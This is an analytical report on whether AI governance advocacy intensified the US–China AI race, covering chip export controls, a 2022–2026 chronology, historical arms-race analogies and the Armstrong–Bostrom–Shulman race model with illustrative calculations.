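# Whether AI governance advocacy intensifies the US–China AI race, and how to value it if it might

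## The dispute and the terms it uses

People who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have spent several years trying to shape American policy towards China. They have argued for limits on chip sales, warned officials that the technology could upset the balance of power, and in a few cases proposed that governments build it themselves. Some critics, including some of their colleagues, think this work intensified the competition between the two countries and made it more dangerous.

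On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, helped prompt the dispute by calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. This was the first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners voted for.

The news upset a number of people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The movement has supplied many of the people and much of the funding in AI safety. Some members wrote that their own community had helped to bring the proposal about. It had spent years telling influential people that human-level AI was close and would be immensely powerful, and they thought someone was bound to conclude that America should build it first. Others replied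 that hardly anyone in the community had argued for a race, and that keeping quiet about what they believed would not have helped.

A donor deciding whether to fund the next AI governance campaign may have a decent estimate of the good it would do if it worked as intended, but almost no idea how it would affect the rivalry between the US and China. The practical problem behind the dispute is how the donor should value the campaign given that uncertainty.

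### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of it. The commissioners combined the two by defining AGI as at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, though a system could meet the first condition and fail the second. Officials still use the words loosely. The Trump administration prefers "superintelligence" for the technology in general, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), while the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

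That last point comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a long article on where the idea of a race came from. The source is useful but partisan, because its author thinks American companies and officials have overstated the race.

Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. Transformer reports that the dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that adding more compute to language models leads to AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI would instead need a body and contact with the physical world. If the American view is right, a country without the best chips will struggle to build AGI. Chips are also easier to police than ideas or data because few firms can make them.

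In this report, export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, mainly to China. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. A company that wants to sell a restricted chip applies to the bureau for a licence, and its chances depend heavily on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits.

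Safety advocates are researchers, funders and policy staff whose stated motive is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They disagree about China. Some pushed for chip controls, while others thought at the time that doing so was a mistake. This definition relies on stated motives because people's motives can be mixed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued for tighter controls on grounds of both safety and democratic advantage, and his company also competes with Chinese developers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer and also funded two of the research institutes that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking.

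A governance project's direct benefit is the good it does through its intended mechanism, leaving aside its effect on rivalry. For a campaign to tighten chip controls, the direct benefit might be that a reckless developer gets fewer chips. The project's race effect is the change it makes to how fast, how carelessly or with how much hostility rivals develop AI. This effect can intensify the race or ease it. Controls might push Beijing into a crash programme, or they might give American developers a large enough lead to slow down and test.

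### Chronology

For events up to the middle of 2025 the outline below mostly follows Transformer.

- 2017: China's State Council publishes its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on AI, a US panel under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warns that the country is unprepared and asks for more military AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.
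- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them, a month before OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 2024: Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner each publish a widely read essay urging the United States and its allies to stay ahead of China.
- November 2024: The USCC proposes its AGI programme.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
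- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halts sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to fit the American limits, and allows them again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
- July 2025: The White House opens its AI Action Plan with the statement that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI.
- December 2025: The administration permits sales to China of the more powerful H200, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* recounts.
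- January 2026: The Commerce Department publishes a rule that lets qualifying H200 applications have case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial.
- March 2026: China's leaders include in their 15th Five-Year Plan a cautious line about exploring paths towards general AI.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping agree to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
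- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department restricts chip sales to foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms, a step covered by Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year, with their disputes over chips unresolved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes.
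- Early December 2026: Congressional leaders agree to attach three chip-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Chip policy and talks at the end of 2026

American chip policy loosened for most of a year and then began to tighten. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. That was roughly a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked for, and some of the approved sales may not have gone through. Nvidia describes its shipments as limited and said in November that it had stopped them.

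The November rule deals with a different route, remote access, in which Chinese firms rent time on American chips in data centres abroad, such as in Singapore, without importing them. It requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to have licences for advanced chips. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

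Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said days later that the controls needed no further tightening, but Congress seems to disagree. Of the three bills in the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in changes to export rules, the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track where their processors end up, and the Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking tools, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None was law in early December because both chambers still had to pass the package.

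The talks continued throughout. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

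Washington tightened its chip controls on a Monday, and its president embraced Xi two days later. This suggests that chip controls don't simply end cooperation, though one week is weak evidence. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with restrictions of its own, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Four questions that people run together

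Someone who blames safety advocates for an AI race is making several claims at once, and evidence for one often does little to support the others.

People disagree about whether a race exists at all. Transformer points out that China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralize control of the country's compute, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Public plans are weak evidence of what a government might do in secret. The absence of a move to centralize compute is better evidence, because such a move would be harder to hide.

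Whether a race exists and whether a given policy intensifies competition are separate questions. Even if China is not racing to AGI, American policy might prompt it to start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, fears this kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. If a race does exist, a particular policy could still slow it. A policy can also do harm without speeding anyone up. When the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that its opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

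Even if chip controls did make matters worse, safety advocates may not have caused them. That depends on their counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the advocates. If the October 2022 controls would have come a year later anyway, the advocates are responsible for one year of controls and its consequences. Defence contractors and AI companies were also warning Washington about China, for their own reasons. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces that month's push for tougher rules to a different trigger, a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing calls the charge groundless.

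If advocates are responsible for the controls, they are responsible for both whatever good the controls did and the controls' effect on the rivalry. Advocates who take credit for the controls and critics who blame them for that effect both tend to forget this.

The last question is how to count a race effect that no one can estimate precisely. Better historical research or better models might narrow the range of plausible answers to the other three questions, but they are unlikely to reduce it to a single number before the donor has to decide. The donor therefore needs a rule for acting on a range.

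### A running example

Consider a campaign for tighter chip controls, with figures invented purely for illustration. Its direct benefit is 10 units, where a unit is some fixed amount of good, such as a particular small cut in the chance of catastrophe. Its race effect is in dispute. Informed people defend values anywhere from −30, if the controls provoke a faster and more hostile Chinese effort, to +20, if they buy time and caution. Adding the direct benefit to each end gives the campaign's total value:

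10 − 30 = −20 at worst, and 10 + 20 = +30 at best.

The campaign does more good than harm if the race effect is better than −10, and the disputed range extends well above and below that figure.

The standard tool for such choices is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. To keep the sum short, pretend that only the two extremes can happen and that the bad one has probability *p*. The campaign's expected value is then

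10 + *p*(−30) + (1 − *p*)(20) = 30 − 50*p*.

This is positive if *p* is below 0.6 and negative if it is above. A donor who puts *p* at 0.5 values the campaign at +5 units and should fund it if nothing better is available. A colleague who puts *p* at 0.7 values it at −5 and should not fund it even if it cost nothing. Neither has evidence that could change the other's mind. A donor who cannot defend any particular *p* cannot say whether the campaign is better or worse than doing nothing, which philosophers call cluelessness.

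Doubt about the campaign's influence lowers the donor's stakes but leaves the sign of the total as uncertain as before. Suppose the campaign has only an even chance of changing policy and achieves nothing otherwise. The expected direct benefit then halves to 5 and the expected race effect to between −15 and +10, so the expected total is between −10 and +15.

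## What an AI race is and what it means to intensify one

Two developers are in a race when each wants to reach the same capability and puts a high value on getting there before the other. The developers can be companies or governments, and the capability here is AGI or superintelligence. Wanting AGI isn't enough for a race, because a developer might want it badly but not much mind coming second.

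In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin describes the version of the race that worries Washington. On this view, the two countries are in a decisive race for AGI, the first to reach it wins a permanent advantage, and the only rational response is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks parts of this story need a closer look.

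Ordinary commercial competition has no such prize for arriving first. A carmaker that adds a voice assistant a year after its rival can still sell cars. Much of what people call China's AI race is this kind of competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots and driverless taxis. In all of these, the runner-up keeps much of the gain.

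An arms build-up, unlike a race, can involve only one side. A state may arm because it has misread its rival. The political scientist Charles Glaser calls a state's decision to arm suboptimal when it is "poorly matched to its security environment". Belfield and Ruhl borrow his term in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* to warn that fears of falling behind can be overblown and costly.

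People can also believe in a race that does not exist. One side then rushes and suffers the downsides of rushing while the other is busy with something else.

The definition covers companies as well as countries. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. A policy aimed at the race between countries can also affect the race among companies, for instance by giving American firms a new reason to hurry.

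### Four meanings of "intensify"

Someone who says that a policy intensified the race could mean any of these:

- developers will reach AGI sooner;
- they will spend less of their money, time and talent on safety;
- the rivals will become more hostile and more secretive;
- more developers will join in.

The four often move together, since a frightened rival hurries, tests less and publishes less. But a ban on chip sales can move them in different directions. A Chinese developer that can't buy enough chips trains smaller models or trains them later, which slows its progress towards AGI. Brookings judges that the chip controls, together with smaller budgets, make it nearly impossible for Chinese firms to match American ones on compute. However, Beijing may see the ban as an attempt to hold China back and become less willing to cooperate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* complains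 that competition over AI, including American efforts to slow Chinese companies, has held up an international framework for safe development.

The ban's effect on the other two is harder to predict. American developers with a longer lead could use the extra time for testing, or they could carry on as before. Some Chinese firms might give up for lack of chips, or Beijing might build a domestic chip industry that later supplies many more of them.

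The race effect in the running example is the sum of all four effects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that slower Chinese progress is worth +12 units, the added hostility is worth −15, and the other two effects are zero. The race effect is then −3, and the campaign's total value is 10 − 3 = +7. A colleague who agrees about everything the ban does, but thinks the hostility is twice as bad, gets a race effect of −18 and a total of −8. This disagreement is about how bad hostility is, so better evidence about chips would not settle it.

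### The harms of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a country that races could lose, set off a war, or contribute to humanity losing control of AI altogether.

They see several routes to war. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a nuclear power that is losing ground might hand its launch decisions to a machine. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could both enter a confrontation expecting to win. A state that sees its rival about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first. They are cautious about this last route, because officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, which makes an attack on data centres hard to imagine. But they think this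 could change if one side's systems were visibly in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

The argument about losing control of AI draws on all four meanings of "intensify". Speed leaves less time to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Competition moves staff and money away from safety research and tempts programmers to loosen restraints. Secrecy makes public debate harder, and hostility makes joint research harder. Extra entrants raise the chance that at least one is reckless, and one reckless developer could be enough to cause a loss of control. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

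A government that fears losing more than it fears the other two dangers will speed up, and so make those two worse. Aschenbrenner's essay argued that a country with a healthy lead could spend part of it on alignment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not strike first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety, in which the Trump administration has shown little interest. That is a fair objection to trusting this particular government with a lead, but it doesn't show that a lead is useless. The paper also doesn't estimate how much a given amount of extra racing adds to any of the three risks, so a donor can use it to judge the likely direction of the race effect but not its size.

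### Whether China is racing to AGI

Chinese government documents on AI mostly concern putting it to use. The AI+ Initiative is modelled on Internet+, a 2015 programme for spreading the internet through the economy. It aims for 70 per cent "penetration" of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though nobody seems sure what the figure measures, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, Transformer reports. The 15th Five-Year Plan includes a cautious line about general AI that commits the government to very little.

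The emphasis had not changed much by October 2026. In guidelines issued that month, the Communist Party leadership and the State Council promoted wider adoption of AI across industry and called for faster breakthroughs in strategically important technologies, along with risk warnings and emergency-response systems (VOA, *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*). VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise found Chinese officials preoccupied with domestic uses they can monitor and steer.

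Beijing's actions are consistent with its documents. It has not centralised the country's compute, and after Washington allowed sales of the H200, it limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate, and thought compute was the way to get there, would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing might still be preparing for a longer contest in which it depends on no other country.

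The test of centralised compute has a weakness, though, because the US government has not centralised compute either, and private companies are leading the American push for AGI. Chinese companies could likewise have joined a race on their own initiative, without a state project.

The stated ambitions of the Chinese firms' leaders make that plausible, but the firms' budgets are small. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The Chinese firms could still be serious about winning. They have less capital and can't freely buy the best chips, and a company desperate to win under those conditions would also build small, efficient models.

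Newer evidence shows that Chinese interest in AGI is growing. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of recent Chinese statements, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, "a very plain idea". In mid-November, an article in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. A leader who believed this warning would have a reason to be careful and perhaps also a reason to want to reach an intelligence explosion first.

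jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may lack the belief that gives the race its stakes, that whoever arrives first stays ahead for good. The public evidence up to December 2026 supports a fairly modest conclusion. Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and their government wants a strong AI industry, but nothing public shows that Beijing values being first enough to pay for a sprint.

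### The "dangerous fiction" argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, goes further. In a book chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In support, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and that nothing suggests an investment on the scale of a Manhattan Project. They think American companies are racing each other to AGI and using fear of China to argue against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story dangerous because it closes off cooperation and could come true.

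The sources on this side are less independent than they look, because Transformer's article draws on his research and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work when they doubt that China is racing.

The best case against him comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, one of the institutes that Open Philanthropy funded. Its researchers say that China has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". They say it funds several routes at once, including large models, brain-inspired systems and the "embodied" systems, such as robots, that some of its top scientists favour. If those scientists are right, the AI+ Initiative's failure to mention AGI is weak evidence that China isn't pursuing it, because putting AI into factories and cities could also be a step towards AGI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's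 Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, add that Chinese leaders pushed to accelerate AI with "unmistakable urgency" after DeepSeek's success in early 2025.

This is good evidence that China wants AGI, but not that it especially values having it before the United States, which a race requires. So Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right to call the race for permanent dominance a fiction, but that word would be wrong for the claim that China is a serious competitor.

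According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, some advocates of racing more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did than that it is already racing. Their case can therefore hold even if China isn't racing now. If China would race regardless, American restraint would gain little, and campaigns that annoyed Beijing would do little harm. China's present plans can't show whether the claim is true, because it is about what Beijing would do in circumstances that haven't arisen.

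### How belief in a race could produce one

Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a matter of national security. Whether it happens depends on how officials interpret the facts as well as on the facts themselves. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took it as proof that the race with China was close and that scrapping Biden's rules had been right. Officials could instead have worried mainly that anyone could download a powerful system. Once officials treat an issue as a matter of national security, arguments about rivals carry more weight and secrecy becomes easier to justify.

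A self-fulfilling prophecy would go through these steps:

1. American officials and companies describe AI as a contest that the country can't afford to lose. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum calls it an "AI arms race" in a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*.
2. Washington acts on the description by restricting chip sales, loosening rules at home and buying more military AI.
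3. Chinese officials can see these actions but not the motives behind them. They infer that the Americans expect AGI to be decisive, or that they mean to keep China down.
4. People in China who favour caution lose ground to people who favour speed.
5. Beijing starts a crash programme, and Americans take it as proof that they were right all along.

The first two steps have happened. The evidence for the fourth is the complaint from the participant in Shanghai, which is only one person's testimony. The fifth has not happened, on Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account. American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017 and the broad chip controls from 2022, so his evidence that China still isn't racing weakens the case that such talk makes it race. He could answer that China has lacked the chips for a sprint, or that its leaders have only recently begun to find AGI credible, and the *Qiushi* article gives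 the second answer some support. Even so, the process looks slower and less certain than the word "prophecy" suggests.

People in Washington can also keep believing in a race even if Beijing does nothing to encourage that belief. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year. People in Washington nevertheless said that the country needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how big.

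### Szilárd, Ellsberg and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, draws a warning for AI from two earlier scares. In August 1939 the physicist Leó Szilárd helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, urging President Roosevelt to take atomic weapons seriously. Szilárd reasonably feared a German bomb, since German scientists had been the first to split the atom. But Germany decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, three years before the American programme produced a weapon.

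The second scare was the missile gap. Minval Politika recounts that after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US Air Force forecast that the Soviets would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the Americans planned to deploy. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked long weeks on how to deter a surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles.

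Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, and that the experts who warned of a missile gap brought the missile build-up forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses, and they assume that the United States would not have sprinted without the experts' urging. It is similarly uncertain how much today's safety advocates change what would have happened without them.

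The two cases also support different claims. Germany never responded to the American bomb project with a crash program of its own, so for Germany the atomic case is an example of a mistaken race rather than a self-fulfilling one. The race that followed was with the Soviet Union, which spied on the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb in 1949. The missile case is closer to a self-fulfilling race, since the Soviets did build up their forces some years after the Americans. But Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the original fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and Chinese leaders have made no comparable boast about AGI.

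Other differences make the comparison less reassuring. Four missiles against forty is a large gap, whereas the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, so China could quickly become a real racer if it chose to. Counting missiles could settle the argument in 1961, but there is no similar way to learn what Chinese leaders want. Companies would also keep building AI for profit if both governments lost interest, which was hardly true of atomic bombs. Finally, Szilárd wanted his own side to build the weapon, so his advocacy was much more like the USCC's proposal for an AGI programme than like a campaign for chip controls.

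Belfield chose these cases as cautionary tales, so they can't show how often such fears are wrong. American intelligence also underestimated the Soviets, expecting them to need a decade to build an atomic bomb.

What happened after each mistake was discovered may be more useful. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no bomb project to deter, but Joseph Rotblat was the only Manhattan Project scientist who resigned for that reason. The United States also did not slow its missile programme after learning about the four Soviet missiles. A donor who helps to start a government AGI programme should not expect it to stop even if the rival turns out not to have one.

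## A basic race model and what export controls do in it

Chip controls can both slow Chinese developers and anger Beijing, so a donor needs a way to judge how much slowing makes up for how much anger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that gives an answer. It began as a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and a journal version followed in 2016. Many later models of AI races start from this one and relax one or more of its assumptions.

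### How the model works

Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, which covers money, talent, chips and anything else that would make it fast if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

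The teams value the possible outcomes as follows:

- winning safely is worth 1;
- a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*;
- a disaster is worth 0.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is how much worse off a team is when a rival wins safely than when the team itself wins. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

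The other important quantity is the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and its nearest rival. Going from no precautions to every precaution lowers a team's score by exactly 1 point, so a gap of 0.2 would offset a fifth of the slowdown that full safety requires of the leader.

American officials sometimes describe the same trade-off between safety and speed. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", which in the model is an argument for a low *s*.

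### Why the follower limits the leader's safety

Suppose the leader and the follower both know how far apart they are. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, but if it takes too many precautions, the follower will overtake it.

1. The leader chooses a safety level *s*. To overtake, the follower must choose a level below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by cutting corners.
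2. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, which is the chance that its own hurried AI turns out to be safe.
3. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of a rival's safe win multiplied by the chance that the win is safe.
4. The follower stays behind as long as (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that leaves the follower unwilling to overtake:

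*s* = Δ/*e* if Δ is smaller than *e*, and *s* = 1 otherwise.

This matches the paper's formula, which gives a safety level of 0.4 for a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower has no reason to overtake, because overtaking is worth just under 0.2 and staying behind is worth 0.2. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

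Δ/*e* is only an upper limit on the leader's safety, and the race could settle on less. A follower that is bound to lose is no worse off if it cuts its own safety further, and the leader would then have to cut too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) addresses this by adding luck, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. This version has a single equilibrium, meaning only one set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. As luck's role shrinks to zero, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e* and the follower's approaches (1 − *e*) times that level. In the example, the follower's level is 0.2, half the leader's.

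Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity. But their derivation doesn't use the leader's enmity, so if the teams differ, only the follower's matters. With the United States ahead, *e* is how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be. American alarm about China then makes no difference unless it changes Beijing's view. The leader's enmity does matter, however, if the outcome of the race depends partly on luck.

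### What controls do to the formula

Controls that reduce China's chip supply widen the gap. They also raise enmity if Beijing concludes that a country willing to cut off its chips would be dangerous if it won the race. The table adds controls to the example, widening the gap to 0.3, and shows three possible effects on enmity.

| Case | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
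|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls, enmity rises by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Safety depends on the ratio of the gap to enmity, so controls help only if they increase the gap by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. In this example, they increase the gap by 50%, so they reduce the risk if enmity grows by less than 50% and increase it if enmity grows by more.

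Enmity can't exceed 1 in the model, so it has less room to grow when relations are already bad. From 0.5 it can double, but from 0.8 it can rise by only a quarter, so any controls that widened the gap by more than a quarter would help. In this model, someone who thinks Beijing already sees American dominance as almost as bad as a disaster should worry less about provoking it. That conclusion depends on the limit of 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could exceed 1 for teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave that case out.

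If the gap is already larger than enmity, the leader takes every precaution and controls can only increase the risk. For example, the risk is zero with a gap of 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, but controls that raised the gap to 0.7 and enmity to 1 would increase it to 30 per cent. When the teams are almost level, even very effective controls achieve little. Doubling a gap of 0.02, with enmity at 0.5, cuts the risk only from 96 to 92 per cent.

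Reducing enmity also raises the ratio, and cutting it by a third has the same effect as widening the gap by half. Bova and colleagues study how companies might do this with a windfall clause, a promise by each to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race is then less bad for a company, so it has less reason to cut corners. In the running example, giving away about 65 per cent of the prize would bring the leader to full safety if the companies considered the money going to its recipients only a fifth as bad as a disaster. It is hard to see who would enforce such a promise between the United States and China.

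Technical research that reduces how much safety precautions slow development would also help, and it needn't annoy anyone. If better methods halved the slowdown from taking every precaution, the same head start would allow twice as much safety. The gap would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the risk would fall from 60 to 20 per cent.

### Why more teams usually make the race riskier

Armstrong and colleagues also work out a race's average risk of disaster before anyone knows which teams will be strong. They draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability matter more than corner-cutting. The table gives the average risk for three sets of values, calculated from their formulas.

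| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Five teams, μ = 2, *e* = 1 | Two teams, μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

With five teams instead of two, the top two tend to be closer in capability (when μ is 2, the average gap falls from 0.67 to 0.33), so the second-best team is more tempted to take risks to overtake the leader. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

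Controls could raise or lower the number of teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It also finds that splitting an industry among more firms makes the race faster and riskier.

In the model, when there are few firms, giving each of them more resources can make the race safer, because they spend part of the extra on safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, presents this as a reason to doubt that restricting computing power always helps. It is a weaker objection to chip controls against China, because those take resources from only one side.

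### Why knowing who is ahead can raise the risk

In all three columns, the race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it has less reason to cut them. When teams that know only their own capability also learn everyone else's, the effect is more complicated.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 2 have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, both think they are probably ahead. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9 and wins, with a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If they learn that they are almost level, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1, the size of its lead, and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

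If the two teams' capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. Once both teams know the gap is 0.8, the stronger team can raise its safety level to 0.8, which reduces the risk from 50 to 20 per cent.

So publicity about capabilities raises the risk when it reveals a close race and lowers it when it reveals a large lead. Armstrong and colleagues find that publicity raises the average risk at maximum enmity if capability matters enough. At lower enmity, publicity can make the race safer when corner-cutting matters more than capability, as in the table's last column.

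Emery-Xu and colleagues find that adding luck to the model leaves fewer cases in which letting rivals see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy. It is more dangerous only when a small lead strongly affects who wins. In their main example (μ = 1.44, *e* = 0.9), that happens once a rival who leads by 0.1 in score wins more than about 65 per cent of the time.

They expect small leads to count for more when a technology builds on an existing one and the route is clear. The AI race is like that if more compute leads to AGI, which is the dominant view in Washington. If AGI instead needs an unforeseeable breakthrough, luck will matter more, and hiding capabilities could be the greater danger.

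If China is close behind the US, and safety advocates' warnings convince both sides of this, the model predicts that both will cut corners on safety. Advocates who use this warning to campaign for chip controls can therefore undermine their own effort, because the controls widen the gap while the advocates tell everyone it is narrow. If the controls succeed, their supporters should want both governments to know that the gap has grown, because a follower that doesn't know how far behind it is won't be discouraged from trying to overtake.

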